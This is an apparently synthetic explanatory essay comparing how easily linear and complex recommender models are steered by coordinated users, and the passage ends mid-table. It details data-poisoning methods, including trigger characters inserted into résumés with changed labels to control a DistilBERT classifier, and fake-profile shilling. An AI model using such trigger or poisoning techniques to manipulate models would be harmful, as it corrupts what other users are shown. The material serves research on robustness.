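# Are complex recommender models easier to steer with small coordinated user changes than linear ones?

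## Recommenders, coordinated users and what steering means

A recommender system is software that chooses a few films, songs or products to show each person from a catalogue too large to browse. Most recommenders rely on collaborative filtering, which uses the past behaviour of all users and needs no description of the items. Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009), in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, explain the idea with a viewer named Joe, who likes three films. The system finds three people who liked the same films and checks what else they liked. All three liked *Saving Private Ryan*, so that film tops Joe's list. Two liked *Dune*, which comes second.

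Joe's list therefore depends on people he has never met. Suppose one of the three strangers had never watched *Saving Private Ryan*, and the one who skipped *Dune* had watched it. *Saving Private Ryan* would then have a count of two and *Dune* a count of three, so *Dune* would come first on Joe's list even though he had done nothing differently.

Because of this dependence, users can shift what the recommender shows to people outside their group if enough of them add the same song to their playlists or give the same film five stars. In *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives*, Karan, Karahalios and colleagues (2025) reported that coordinated changes had a muted effect on a linear model and a much sharper one on a language model. This raises the question of whether complex recommenders are easier to steer than simple ones.

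### Six kinds of recommender

Take a viewer, Ana, who has watched *Alien* and then *Blade Runner*. The system has to choose between *Dune* and *Titanic* for her next film. (The numbers in Ana's case are only there to show the arithmetic.)

The crudest method is popularity ranking. If 900 people have watched *Titanic* and 400 have watched *Dune*, the method ranks *Titanic* above *Dune* for Ana and everyone else.

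An item-to-item linear model personalizes the list by adding up weights. A well-known example is EASE, introduced in *Embarrassingly Shallow Autoencoders for Sparse Data* (Steck, 2019). Its input is a row of ones and zeros, one entry per film, with ones for *Alien* and *Blade Runner*. The model has a weight for every ordered pair of films. The weights from *Alien* and *Blade Runner* might be 0.3 and 0.2 to *Dune*, and −0.1 and 0.05 to *Titanic*. *Dune* then scores 0.5 and *Titanic* −0.05, so *Dune* ranks higher. The weights depend on which films occur together in all users' histories, so a stranger's viewing can affect what Ana is recommended.

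Matrix factorization gives each user and each item a short vector and predicts a rating from their inner product. If Ana's vector is (0.9, −0.2) and that of *Dune* is (0.8, 0.1), the score is 0.72 − 0.02 = 0.70. *Titanic*, at (−0.1, 0.9), gets −0.27. People often call this a linear model, but it is linear only in one set of vectors at a time. *Revisiting the Performance of iALS on Item Recommendation Benchmarks* (Rendle, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) explains that if the item vectors are fixed, finding each user's vector is an ordinary linear regression. The same is true for finding each item's vector if the user vectors are fixed. But training has to find both sets, and doubling both vectors quadruples the score. When a group of users changes its clicks, the item vectors move, the user vectors adjust to them, and the item vectors then move again, so twice the clicks may not have twice the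 effect.

Graph models start from the network of who watched what and pass vectors along its links. In LightGCN, which He, Li and colleagues (2020), in *LightGCN*, introduced, Ana's vector takes in those of her films, which have taken in those of their other viewers. The final score is again an inner product, so the input is the network and the output is a ranking with, say, *Dune* above *Titanic*. The design makes one user's pull on another easy to write down. After two steps, the weight of user *v* in the vector of user *u* is

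c(v→u) = 1 / (√|N_u| · √|N_v|) × Σ 1/|N_i|,

where |N_u| and |N_v| are the numbers of items in the two histories, |N_i| is the number of users who have item *i*, and the sum runs over the items that both users share. Suppose Ben, like Ana, has watched two films, and they share one that ten people have seen. The coefficient is 1/2 × 1/10 = 0.05. If a thousand people have seen the shared film, it falls to 0.0005. If Ben has watched eight films instead of two, with the ten-viewer film still the only one in common, it falls to 0.025. A stranger with a short history and an obscure film in common with Ana thus pulls harder than a heavy viewer who shares only a hit.

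Transformer recommenders take the order of events into account. *Self-Attentive Sequential Recommendation* (Kang and McAuley, 2018) introduced the standard one, SASRec. Given the sequence *Alien*, *Blade Runner*, it scores every film as the next in line, and reversing the two films can change the resulting list. For each sequence, the model computes how much each earlier film should count, then applies a further non-linear step. It receives each film only as an ID number. Playlist continuation on music services works the same way, taking a few songs and returning a ranked list of songs to follow.

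In a language-model-based recommender, a pretrained language model reads the user's history as text. For example, it might read a sentence saying that a viewer has watched *Alien* and *Blade Runner*, followed by candidate titles, and output *Dune*. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models*, distinguish these systems from those in which a language model only assists a conventional recommender, for instance by turning item descriptions into vectors. Their survey lists ByteDance's HLLM, Kuaishou's OneRec and Amazon's Rufus among the deployed systems that use language models in some role. *When Transformers Meet Recommenders* (2025) describes a hybrid that joins SASRec to a fine-tuned language model.

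With this last type, other people's clicks affect Ana's list only if the developer trains the language model on interaction data or feeds in such data by another route. If the model uses only Ana's own history and a fixed list of candidates, a collective of other users cannot steer her list.

### What "more complex" can mean

The word "complex" covers several properties, and a model can have one without the others. The table shows four of them for MovieLens-1M, a small, widely used data set with 6,040 users and 3,416 films after filtering. For models that use vectors, the counts assume 50 numbers per vector.

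| Recommender | Learned numbers | Non-linear? | Reads text? | Pretrained? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popularity ranking | 3,416 counts | No | No | No |
| Item-to-item linear (EASE) | about 11.7 million | No | No | No |
| Matrix factorization | about 0.47 million | Linear in each set of vectors while the other is fixed | No | No |
| Graph model (LightGCN) | about 0.47 million | Linear passing of vectors, then an inner product | No | No |
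| Transformer (SASRec) | about 0.2 million | Yes | No | No |
| Language-model-based | usually billions | Yes | Usually | Yes |

The linear model EASE has more than fifty times as many parameters as the transformer SASRec. On one of Steck's own data sets, with 41,140 songs, EASE's matrix has about 1.7 billion entries. EASE should therefore be easier to steer than SASRec if steerability grows with the number of parameters, and harder if it grows with non-linearity. If a recommender based on a language model turns out to be easier to steer than EASE, the cause could be its use of text, its pretraining or its non-linearity.

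Complex models are also not reliably more accurate than simple ones. When He and colleagues removed the non-linear steps and learned transformations from an earlier graph model, recall on one data set rose from 0.1547 to 0.1742. The linear model EASE beat several deep models on most of the data sets Steck tried, and researchers still build on it. *Alternatives to Shallow Autoencoders for Collaborative Filtering* (Mallea, Nebot and Mugica, 2026), for example, presents variants that add relations between users. A linear recommender is therefore a serious option for a platform, so how it responds to coordinated users matters in practice.

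### Collectives and fake accounts

From here on, a collective means a group of real users who agree to change their behaviour in the same way to alter a model's output. Their signal is the pattern they plant, such as an added song. Shilling is also meant to alter a model's output, but it uses fake accounts or ratings to promote or demote an item, often for money.

Fans who join a campaign are more constrained than shillers because they still want playlists worth listening to. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems* (Baumann and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) therefore allows each member at most one edit to a playlist, such as inserting one song. A shiller can invent the entire profile and fill it with whatever moves the model most.

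The training procedure, however, receives only rows of data. If a thousand fans and a thousand fake accounts produce the same playlists, and the rest of the data is the same, the resulting model is the same too. Experiments on shilling are therefore relevant to collectives, although fake accounts add rows, whereas a collective usually alters existing ones. Also, a profile that an attacker has optimised shows how far a model can move, which may be much further than fans would move it by adding one song each.

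### Measuring the effect

The participation share is the fraction of users, or of training data, that the collective controls. If 1,000 listeners out of a million take part, the share is 0.1%.

The most common measure of the result is the hit ratio at *k*, or HR@k, which is the fraction of users who have a given item among their top *k* recommendations. If the collective's song reaches the top ten of 50 listeners out of 10,000, HR@10 is 0.5%. Karan and colleagues divide the value after the action by the value before it to get the relative hit ratio. In Kang and McAuley's work, as in most work on accuracy, Hit@10 has a different meaning. It is how often the item a user actually chose next appears in the top ten, so a high value means good predictions and doesn't measure the effect of a collective's campaign.

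Amplification sets the result against the effort. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner define it as

Amp(α) = (S(α) − S(0)) / α,

where α is the participation share and S(α) is the fraction of playlists for which the target song is recommended. A collective with 0.1% of the playlists that lifts a new song from nothing to 0.5% of recommendation lists has an amplification of 5. At a value of 1, the song's presence in the recommendations matches its presence in the training data.

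These measures can disagree about which of two models is easier to steer. Suppose a collective of 1% of users raises its item from 0.1% to 1% of users' lists in one recommender, and from 5% to 8% in another. The relative hit ratio is 10 in the first and 1.6 in the second, but the amplification is 0.9 in the first and 3 in the second. For a brand-new item, the relative hit ratio is undefined because the starting value is zero.

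Measuring the effect at a single participation share also reveals little about how it changes as more users take part. The response curve, which plots the effect on recommendations against participation share, shows whether the effect rises gradually or jumps at a threshold. Part of any jump comes from the list's cutoff, since an item in eleventh place doesn't appear in a top-ten list. Popularity ranking is the most extreme case, because a few more views can move the collective's film from eleventh place to tenth and raise HR@10 from 0 to 100%, setting aside users who have already watched it. In a personalised recommender, the film has to overtake a different tenth item for each user, so it can enter users' lists at different participation shares, which makes the curve smoother. A sharp response therefore doesn't prove that the model is complex.

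### Sensitivity and steerability

Sensitivity is how much recommendations change, in any direction, after a small change in the data. Steerability is how far a collective can move them towards a result it has chosen. Suppose a fan group wants a certain song in Ana's top ten. In one recommender, the group's action replaces five of her ten songs, but none of the new ones is the target. The old and new lists share five of fifteen distinct songs, an overlap of 0.33, and the group has gained nothing. In another recommender, the action replaces only one song, and the target enters in tenth place. The group has steered this recommender even though it is less sensitive, with the two lists sharing nine of eleven distinct songs, an overlap of 0.82.

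*Rank List Sensitivity of Recommender Systems to Interaction Perturbations* (Oh, Ustun and colleagues, 2022) shows how large the first effect can be. The researchers deleted one randomly chosen interaction from data sets of 134,000 to 1.3 million interactions, retrained four neural recommenders with the same random seed, and compared all users' rankings before and after. On a scale where identical rankings score 1 and two random shuffles score about 0.5, most results fell between 0.75 and 0.95, and some dropped below 0.6, though accuracy barely changed. They attribute this to the way one altered batch of training data slightly changes the parameters, and so every later update, and to a training objective that depends only on how high the true next item ranks, which leaves the order of the other items loosely constrained.

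A fan group could not have used these changes, because the lists did not move in a direction anyone had chosen. The measured sensitivity also depends on which interaction is deleted. On a data set of visits to places, LatentCross was the most stable of the four recommenders when the deletion was random, with a score of 0.93. When Oh and colleagues deleted the interaction with the most later interactions depending on it, the score fell to 0.67, the worst of the four. Since all four models were neural, the experiment doesn't show whether a linear recommender would have been more stable.

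One can test whether a more complex model is easier to steer by comparing how far it and a simpler model move towards the collective's aim, given the same data, action and participation share. A good test would use one measure throughout and try several participation shares, since the model that moves further at one share may move less at another. It would also repeat the training, so that ordinary variation between runs is not mistaken for steering.

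Tuning is harder to get right. Rendle and colleagues tuned matrix factorization by hand on four benchmarks where earlier researchers had found it weak, and it beat every other reported method on at least half of the measures. Poor tuning can also distort a comparison of steerability. The penalty that keeps a model's weights small also limits how far a small group's data can shift them, so a badly chosen penalty can make a simple recommender look harder or easier to steer for reasons unrelated to its simplicity.

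## The 2025 study that drew the contrast

Karan and colleagues were studying what happens when two collectives act on the same model at once, so they did not run a test of this kind. They presented their paper in June 2025 at the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency. The contrast between linear and complex models takes up a sentence or two in their summary of results. It does not appear in the abstract or in the plain-language account they published the same month.

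The evidence comes from experiments on three models: a logistic regression that predicts people's income, a small language model that sorts résumés by job, and a matrix factorization that recommends films. The contrast is between the income model, which is the linear case, and the résumé model. Both are classifiers, which put each input into a category, so the contrast doesn't include a recommender.

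### The linear case

The income model predicts whether a person's income is high or low. It uses the Adult Income data set, in which each row describes one person, including their occupation. In one collective, people in craft and repair jobs want the model to class their occupation as high-income. In the other, executives and managers want theirs classed as low-income. Each of these two occupations makes up 12–13% of the data. Members change only their own income label, to "high" in the first collective and "low" in the second. Karan and colleagues then trained the model on the altered data and checked how many people in each occupation it classified as the collective wanted.

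Larger collectives achieved little more than small ones. The model put about 9% of craft workers in the high-income class when none of them took part, and only 10–15% when all of them did. For managers, the model gave the desired answer 82% of the time at the start, 85% when a tenth of them took part (a little over 1% of the data), 91% when half did and 98% when all did. The two groups interfered with each other only mildly. When all the managers also took part, the craft workers' result fell from 10% to 3%.

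The result for craft workers is hard to explain by linearity. Logistic regression adds up weighted features and turns the total into a probability. Suppose the model has a separate yes-or-no feature for each occupation. Fitting it without a penalty on large weights then forces

Σ (yᵢ − pᵢ) = 0,

where the sum runs over all craft workers in the training data, yᵢ is 1 for a high-income label and 0 otherwise, and pᵢ is the predicted probability of a high income. If every craft worker has switched to a high-income label, every yᵢ is 1, so every pᵢ has to approach 1. The model should then class nearly all craft workers in the test data as high-income. Even if only half had switched, the average predicted probability would be at least 0.5, and many craft workers would cross the line between the two classes. An ordinary penalty would hardly alter this when an eighth of the data pushes in one direction.

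Something else must have limited the effect. The model may have received occupation as a single number, such as 3 for craft and 4 for management. A linear model has one weight for that number, so it cannot raise an occupation in the middle of the list without also raising those on one side of it. A very strong penalty could have a similar effect. In either case, a linear model with a different set-up could have responded strongly to the same collective.

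### The résumé experiment

The language model is DistilBERT, a compact version of Google's BERT already trained on general text. Karan and colleagues trained it further on 20,000 résumés to predict which of ten computing jobs each one fits, and tested it on another 5,000. They took the design from *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023). Each member of a collective inserts a chosen character after every 20 words of their résumé and changes the job label to the collective's target. After training, the researchers insert the same character into every test résumé. The success rate is the fraction of these résumés that the model assigns to the target job.

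The study used two target jobs, software developer and web developer, and two pairs of characters. One pair, the curly brackets { and }, appears fewer than 30 times in the roughly 25,000 original résumés. The other pair, the rare Unicode punctuation marks U+2E17 and U+2E18, never appears. The table gives each collective's success rate at several participation shares. Each collective faced a rival using the other character of the pair, but the rival had only 25 résumés, so the figures should be close to what each collective would achieve alone.

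| Participation share | Résumés altered | Software developer, { | Web developer, } | Software developer, U+2E17 | Web developer, U+2E18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125% | 25 | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| 0.25% | 50 | 60% | 0% | 90% | 10% |
| 0.5% | 100 | 90% | 70% | 100% | 50% |
| 1% | 200 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| 2% | 400 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The second column of results shows a threshold most clearly. Fifty web developers using a curly bracket succeed with none of the test résumés, 100 succeed with 70%, and 200 succeed with all of them. The software developers' apparently much better result with 25 résumés is probably due mostly to the job they chose. Hardt and colleagues report that half of all résumés in this data set carry the software developer label, against 23% for web developer, so a model that has learned nothing about the inserted character would still often predict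 "software developer".

A single collective was just as effective in the original experiment. Hardt and colleagues trained more than 2,000 models and found that a collective could reliably control the output with fewer than 125 of 25,000 résumés. They also found that it made little difference whether members inserted the character every 10 words or every 50.

These collectives followed their instructions perfectly, which real ones seldom do. In *Sync or Sink*, Karan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) repeated the résumé experiment with members who made mistakes. In one version, some members used the wrong character and also gave a random job label. As more members did this, the success rate of a collective with 0.5% of the résumés fell from nearly 100% to below 60%. A collective with 0.25% of the résumés in which 10% of members made mistakes did better than one with 0.5% in which 40% did. The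 larger collective still had more members who followed the instructions correctly, about 60 compared with 45, so the mistakes themselves must have reduced its success. The success rate of a 0.5% collective fell much less when members got only the character wrong and gave the correct label.

### When two collectives clash

With the two curly brackets, the collectives sometimes helped each other. Fifty web developers using } had a success rate of 0% when 25 software developers used {, but 80% when 200 did. With U+2E17 and U+2E18, the collectives worked against each other. When each had 1% of the résumés, the software developers succeeded 90% of the time and the web developers 10%. Raising only the web developers' share to 1.5% changed the rates to 100% for the web developers and 0% for the software developers.

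Karan and colleagues estimate that the web developers needed nearly twice the participation of their rivals to succeed. The ratio was closest to two for small groups. The web developers needed 1% of the résumés when their rivals had 0.5%, but had a 90% success rate with 2% when their rivals had 1.5%. In the paper's headline result, a collective with a success rate of nearly 100% on its own could drop to nearly 25% when a rival was present.

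The collectives clashed even though they had picked different characters and different jobs. Karan and colleagues traced the problem to the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into numbered pieces before the model receives it. It gave U+2E17 and U+2E18 the same number, so the model received one signal paired with different jobs. A test with identical characters and different target jobs also hurt both groups, while groups with different characters and the same target job did each other no noticeable harm.

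*Sync or Sink* includes a formula that fits this explanation. Suppose the model always predicts the most probable label, and nobody outside the two collectives uses either signal. The success rate of a collective with participation share α₁, facing a rival with share α₂, is then at least

1 − (α₂/α₁) × overlap × gap.

The overlap is the fraction of the rival's data that contains the first collective's signal. The gap, at most 1, is how much more strongly the rival's data associates that signal with some other label. The tokenizer makes the two rare characters identical, so the overlap is 1, and the gap is 1 because every rival names a different job. The formula then guarantees no success when the groups are equal in size, and 50% when one is twice as large as the other. When the tokenizer keeps the characters apart, as it evidently did with the curly brackets, the overlap is zero and the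 rival does not lower the guaranteed success rate. These guarantees are minimums, so they are consistent with both the web developers' 100% success rate at twice their rivals' share and the software developers' 90% at equal size. The 90% may again come from the frequency of the software developers' target job.

Karan and colleagues warn that complex models can treat behaviours that look different as the same. In this case, though, the tokenizer merged the two characters before the language model processed them. A linear classifier using the same tokenizer would have received the same merged character and had the same conflict.

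### The recommender experiment

The third experiment is the only one with a recommender. Karan and colleagues used matrix factorization on MovieLens 100k, which holds 100,000 film ratings by 943 people. Collectives had 10, 20 or 50 members (about 1%, 2% or 5% of users). Each collective chose 10 of the films that its members rated most highly. Members then gave all 10 films five stars to promote them or one star to demote them. The researchers retrained the model and measured the relative hit ratio of the films in users' top 10 recommendations. They repeated each setting 100 times and retuned the model for each simulation.

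The researchers also varied how similar each collective's members were. They grouped users into 10 clusters by taste and gave each collective a home cluster. With a homogeneity setting of 1, every member came from the home cluster, while a setting of 0.1 drew members about equally from all 10 clusters.

Group size had the largest effect. Groups of 50 moved their films further than groups of 10 or 20, whether they were promoting or demoting them. Homogeneity made almost no difference to promotion, but groups with some variety among members tended to be better at demotion than groups drawn from a single cluster. Relative hit ratios in the charts range from about 0.6 to 1.2, so demotion could cut the targeted films' appearances in top-ten lists by a third or more, while promotion added perhaps a fifth.

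Karan and colleagues suggest that demotion is easier because a film only needs to fall out of the top ten, whereas a promoted film has to outrank many others for one of ten places. The choice of films probably contributed too, because a collective picks films that its members already like. A promoter may only be able to raise a rating from four stars to five, while a demoter can lower it from four to one, three times the change. An experiment with films that members had never rated might show a smaller difference between promoting and demoting.

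When two collectives acted together, the researchers subtracted the relative hit ratio that one achieved alone from the ratio it achieved with the other present. Two groups that promoted different films helped each other slightly, as did two that demoted different films. A promoting group and a demoting group hindered each other, even though the researchers had chosen home clusters as far apart in taste as possible. Collectives can therefore interfere with each other in a matrix factorization model as well as in a language model.

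### Does complexity explain the contrast?

The summary of results attributes the difference to the models: "efficacy of algorithmic collective action increases as the complexity of models increase". But the experiments differ in much more than the model.

| | Income classifier | Résumé classifier | Film recommender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Logistic regression | DistilBERT | Matrix factorization |
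| Members' action | Change the income label | Insert a character and change the job label | Give ten films five stars or one star |
| Signal outside the collective | In up to about an eighth of the data | Almost absent | The films have ratings from other users |
| Who counts towards success | Everyone in the occupation | Test résumés with the character added | All users |
| Measure | Fraction in the desired class | Fraction given the target job | Relative hit ratio |

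The rarity of the signal could produce much of the contrast by itself. In the résumé experiment, a collective that controls 0.5% of the training data has 100 members. They supply essentially all the examples in which the chosen character appears every 20 words, and all 100 are labeled with the same job. In the income experiment, a collective of craft workers of the same relative size makes up only 4% of craft workers. The other 96% keep their original labels, most of which are presumably "low income". The training data therefore gives any kind of model much stronger evidence for the résumé collective's pattern than for the craft workers'.

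The collectives also had different goals. The résumé collective succeeds if the model reacts to its character, and the researchers put that character into every test résumé. Predictions for résumés without the character could stay the same. A fan group on a music service usually wants to reach listeners who have done nothing unusual. The closest equivalent to the résumé experiment would be a recommender that shows a target film only to people who have also watched an obscure film the collective chose as a marker. That may be much easier than getting the target shown to everyone.

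Even with the same language model, the result depends heavily on what members of the collective can do. Hardt and colleagues tested collectives that could insert a character but could not change job labels, so only people who already had the target label took part. The model began to include the target job among its predicted labels when about 10% of the résumés with that label contained the character. For software developers, that was about 5% of the whole data set. The collective could not reliably make the target job the model's top prediction, even when up to 40% of those résumés contained the character. When members could also change the labels, the collective had needed less than 0.5% of all the data. Changing what members could do therefore made about as large a difference as Karan and colleagues attribute to model complexity.

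Hardt and colleagues also found that the same collectives had less success when the language model trained for fewer passes over the data. A developer who stops training early might therefore get a model that is harder to steer than the one in these experiments.

The film recommender results cannot settle the question either. A collective with 5% of users changed the relative hit ratio by only a few tenths, while a résumé collective gained full control with 1%, but the two measures are not comparable. The relative hit ratio depends on how common the films were in users' lists beforehand, whereas the success rate was measured on résumés that all contain the signal. Karan and colleagues also did not test a second recommender on the same films, or any recommender based on a language model.

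The researchers acknowledge that they studied only a BERT-based classifier and classical matrix factorization, and leave larger models and other data sets to future work. They expect similarly striking results from larger language models, partly because earlier work on data poisoning, the deliberate corruption of training data, suggests that small amounts of data influence complex models more. Their own experiments give this reasonable hypothesis little support. They do show that a pretrained language model can learn an association with a rare signal from one or two hundred examples when the collective also controls the labels.

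### A like-for-like version

The simplest check of the contrast would be to train a linear classifier on the same résumés, with the same members inserting the same curly bracket and changing the same labels. The classifier could use counts of the same tokens that DistilBERT receives, and it would have a weight from each token to each job. Since almost no other résumé contains the bracket, little in the data would prevent a large weight from the bracket to the target job. The linear model might therefore learn the signal from 100 résumés just as DistilBERT does, unless a penalty kept the weight small. If it did learn the signal, complexity would not explain the sharp response in this task.

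For recommenders, the action has to be one that every model can use as input. Changing a film's rating from four stars to five affects a matrix factorization trained on ratings, but not EASE or SASRec, which in their usual form record only that a person watched the film. Adding a film to a viewing history works for all of them, and the added title can be given to a language model as text. The same members would add the same film at the same point in their histories, and the researchers would retrain every model, including the language model, on the changed histories.

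They would then calculate the fraction of users outside the collective who have the target film in their top ten, with every model ranking the same set of films. The main measure would be the change in that fraction. Before adding any collective, they should tune each model with similar effort on the unaltered data. They could then keep those settings fixed, or retune every model after the action, as a platform might.

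EASE and a language model differ in many ways, so even a fair comparison between them would not show which differences mattered. Researchers could isolate non-linearity by comparing EASE with a non-linear model that also takes a row of ones and zeros as input. They could isolate pretraining by training the same language-model architecture twice on the altered histories, once from its pretrained weights and once from random ones. Giving the pretrained model ID numbers instead of film titles would show how much of the effect depends on text.

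## How linear recommenders respond to coordinated changes

Karan and colleagues' linear model was a classifier, and its muted response may have come from how they encoded occupations. But the weights of EASE, a linear item-to-item recommender, follow from an exact formula, so one can calculate how any group of users changes them.

### From viewing counts to weights

Let X be the table of ones and zeros with a row for each user and a column for each film. Training EASE means finding a table of weights, B, such that X multiplied by B comes as close as possible to X itself. Steck writes this as minimizing

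‖X − XB‖² + λ‖B‖², with Bᵢᵢ = 0 for every film i.

The first term adds up the squared errors. The second is a penalty on large weights, and λ sets its strength. Without the condition on Bᵢᵢ, the model could predict each film from itself and learn nothing about how films relate. The solution is

P = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ and Bᵢⱼ = −Pᵢⱼ / Pⱼⱼ,

where Bᵢⱼ is the weight from film i to film j, and I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

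XᵀX is a table of counts. The entry for two films is the number of users who have watched both, and each diagonal entry is the number who have watched that film. Training uses no other data, so a collective can act only through these counts. A member who has watched 50 films and adds the target film raises the target's own count and 50 pair counts by one each.

Under this formula, the weights also move gradually. If a collective changes the counts by a table Δ, P changes by −P′ΔP, where P′ is the new P. Adding λ to the diagonal keeps P no larger than 1/λ, so P can change by at most the size of Δ divided by λ². A small change in the counts therefore cannot change the weights abruptly, and a larger λ lowers this limit. The formula also has no random starting point, so retraining EASE on the same data gives the same weights.

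### A smooth score and an abrupt recommendation

Take a catalogue with only two films, a popular one and the target. Suppose *n* people have watched the popular film, *t* have watched the target and *c* have watched both. The matrix to invert has n + λ and t + λ on its diagonal and c in the other two places. In the inverse, the entries needed for the weight are −c and n + λ, each divided by the same number, which cancels. The weight from the popular film to the target is therefore

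c / (n + λ).

With n = 1,000, λ = 100 and c = 5, the weight is 5/1,100, or about 0.0045. If ten of the popular film's viewers agree to add the target to their histories, c rises to 15 and the weight rises to about 0.0136.

A real catalogue has many more films, but the formula is still nearly right if few people watch the others along with these two. For someone who has watched only the popular film, a candidate's score is its weight from that film. Suppose the last film on this person's list has a weight of 0.0127.

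| Members who add the target | Weight | On the list? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0045 | No |
| 5 | 0.0091 | No |
| 8 | 0.0118 | No |
| 9 | 0.01273 | Yes |
| 10 | 0.0136 | Yes |

Each member raises the target's score by 0.0009, but only the ninth changes the viewer's list. Everyone else who has watched only the popular film has the same list, so the target enters all their lists at once.

How much ten extra viewers matter depends on how many people had already watched both films. Steck points out that chance variation in a co-occurrence count is roughly the square root of the count. For a count of 5, that is about 2, so ten extra viewers stand out. If 400 people had already watched both films, chance variation would be about 20, and the same ten would raise the weight only from 0.364 to 0.373.

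### What the penalty damps

Ten members raise the weight by 10/(n + λ), where n is the number of people who have watched the film they start from. With λ = 100, the increase is 0.009 for a film with 1,000 viewers and 0.083 for one with 20. The linear model therefore responds weakly only when the members are a small part of the film's audience.

The penalty reduces the ten members' effect most for films with few viewers. Raising λ from 10 to 1,000 halves their effect on the weight from the film with 1,000 viewers, but cuts their effect on the weight from the film with 20 viewers from 0.33 to 0.01.

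However, smaller weights do not always lead to fewer recommendations. For the person who has watched only the popular film, a larger λ lowers the scores of the target and its rivals in about the same proportion. If λ were 1,000, the target would still need nine members to get onto the list.

The penalty can change the ranking when someone's history mixes popular and rare films. Suppose a viewer has watched both the film with 1,000 viewers and the one with 20. Ten of those 20 viewers have added the target film, while a rival film shares 200 viewers with the popular one. With λ = 10, the target scores 10/30 = 0.33 and the rival 200/1,010 = 0.20, so the target ranks higher. With λ = 100, the target scores 0.08 and the rival 0.18, so the rival ranks higher.

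Developers normally choose λ for accuracy and can search a wide range of values. For a variant of EASE with weights between users, Mallea and colleagues tried values from 10 to 1,000,000 and chose 1,000. Two platforms with the same linear model but different values of λ could therefore differ considerably in how much a small group of users can change the recommendations.

### Who takes part also matters

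The calculation so far has ignored what else the members have watched. Suppose 50 of the popular film's 1,000 viewers have also watched a niche film, and all ten members come from these 50. Five people outside the niche had already watched the target. With λ = 100, the weight *a* from the popular film and the weight *b* from the niche film now have to satisfy

1,100a + 50b = 15
50a + 150b = 10.

The solution is a = 0.0108 and b = 0.063. The niche film gets most of the weight because it better predicts who has watched the target. People who have watched both films now have a score of 0.074 for the target, while those who have watched only the popular film have a score of 0.0108, below the cutoff of 0.0127. Raising their score past the cutoff would take 14 members from the niche, compared with nine whose other films have nothing in common. A fan group with a shared niche taste would thus mostly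 promote its film to people who already have that taste.

At the extreme, members could all add an obscure marker film that nobody else has watched, much as the résumé collectives inserted a rare character. If *m* members have both the marker and the target, the weight from the marker to the target is about m/(m + λ). With λ = 100, ten members produce a weight of 0.09, a hundred produce 0.5 and 900 produce 0.9. The linear model learns the rare signal, and the weight rises smoothly with the number of members.

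### A limit on the average effect

Theory also suggests that responses should be muted. *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems* (Yan and Van Roy, 2009) proves that manipulators can have only a limited average effect on linear recommenders, though it uses "linear" in an unusual sense. The recommenders it studies estimate the probability of every possible set of ratings a user might give. Such a recommender is linear if its estimate from two combined data sets is the average of its estimates from each, weighted by the number of profiles in each. If manipulators supply a fraction *r* of the profiles, the estimate is therefore a weighted average, with weight *r* on the estimate from manipulated profiles and 1 − *r* on the estimate from honest ones.

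As a user rates more items, the part of the mixture that describes that user less well loses weight, which helps protect honest users from manipulation. Suppose manipulators supply 10% of the profiles, and each of an honest user's ratings is half as probable under the manipulated part as under the honest one. After five ratings, the manipulated part's weight falls from 10% to about 0.35%.

Yan and Van Roy measure distortion by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. They prove that its average over a user's first *n* ratings is at most

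(1/n) × ln(1/(1 − r)).

The limit holds even if the manipulators coordinate and know all the honest data. It also implies that predicted ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1, change by at most

√( ln(1/(1 − r)) / 2n )

in root-mean-square terms, an average that gives large changes extra weight. If 10% of profiles are manipulated, this is below 0.05 once a user has rated 22 items. If half are, it takes 139.

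A fan group, though, cares about one item, and Yan and Van Roy say their result does not protect individual products. Their formula implies that the squared changes across all of a user's predicted ratings can add up to at most half of ln(1/(1 − r)), which is 0.053 for a 10% share. If the whole change fell on one film, its predicted rating could move by 0.23, or nearly one star on a five-star scale. With a 1% share, it could move by 0.07.

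The theorem does not cover EASE. EASE does not estimate probabilities, and a group's effect on its weights depends on the group's share of a film's viewers, so ten people out of a million users can matter if they are half the viewers of a rare film.

Yan and Van Roy also tested three methods on Netflix ratings of 500 films. They started with 4,000 real users and added 444, 1,714 or 4,000 fake profiles, each giving top ratings to the same half of the films. Their linear method and a naive Bayes method both stayed below the limit. The naive Bayes method sorts users into overlapping types and becomes linear, by their definition, as the data grow. A nearest-neighbour method, which predicts from the ratings of the ten most similar users, far exceeded the limit.

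They explain the failure with a constructed case in which half the profiles are manipulated. The false profiles copy the honest ones and add wrong ratings for items the honest ones left unrated. They therefore stay among the user's nearest neighbours however many items the user rates, and the error in predicted ratings stays at about 0.24. Averaging the ratings of similar users is one of the simplest ways to recommend items, so a simple method can be easier to manipulate than a more complex one.

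### A threshold inside a linear method

In EASE, only the cutoff of the list produced a jump. Other linear methods also have a cutoff in training. Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026), in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, study one based on singular value decomposition, which splits a table of ratings into a sum of patterns called components. Each component links a set of users to a set of items and has a strength, called its singular value. Their recommender keeps only the components whose singular value is above a limit, α. It then shows each user the item with the highest predicted rating, breaking ties in favor of the most popular item.

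The limit represents how little a platform can learn about each user. No service can show every user every item, so it may never detect weak patterns. Once the components are fixed, the method predicts a user's ratings by multiplying their actual ratings by a fixed table of weights, so it is linear, like EASE.

Suppose four fans rate only the target film, each with a 1, and nobody else rates it. Their component has a singular value of √4 = 2. If *m* more accounts do the same, it becomes √(4 + m). Let the limit α be 5, and suppose all the components of mainstream taste have singular values above 5. With 21 extra accounts, the fans' singular value is √25 = 5, which is not above the limit, so the recommender discards their component, predicts a rating of zero for every film and shows them the most popular one. One more account raises the singular value to √26, or about 5.1, so the recommender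 keeps the component and shows the fans the target film.

Ridge regression, which has a gradual penalty, handles the same data differently. It is EASE without the condition that a film may not predict itself, and Mallea and colleagues give its weights as (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀX. For these fans, it predicts a rating of (4 + m)/(4 + m + λ), with λ = 25 in the table.

| Extra accounts | Singular value | Predicted rating with a hard limit | Predicted rating with a gradual penalty |
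|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 3 | 0 | 0.26 |
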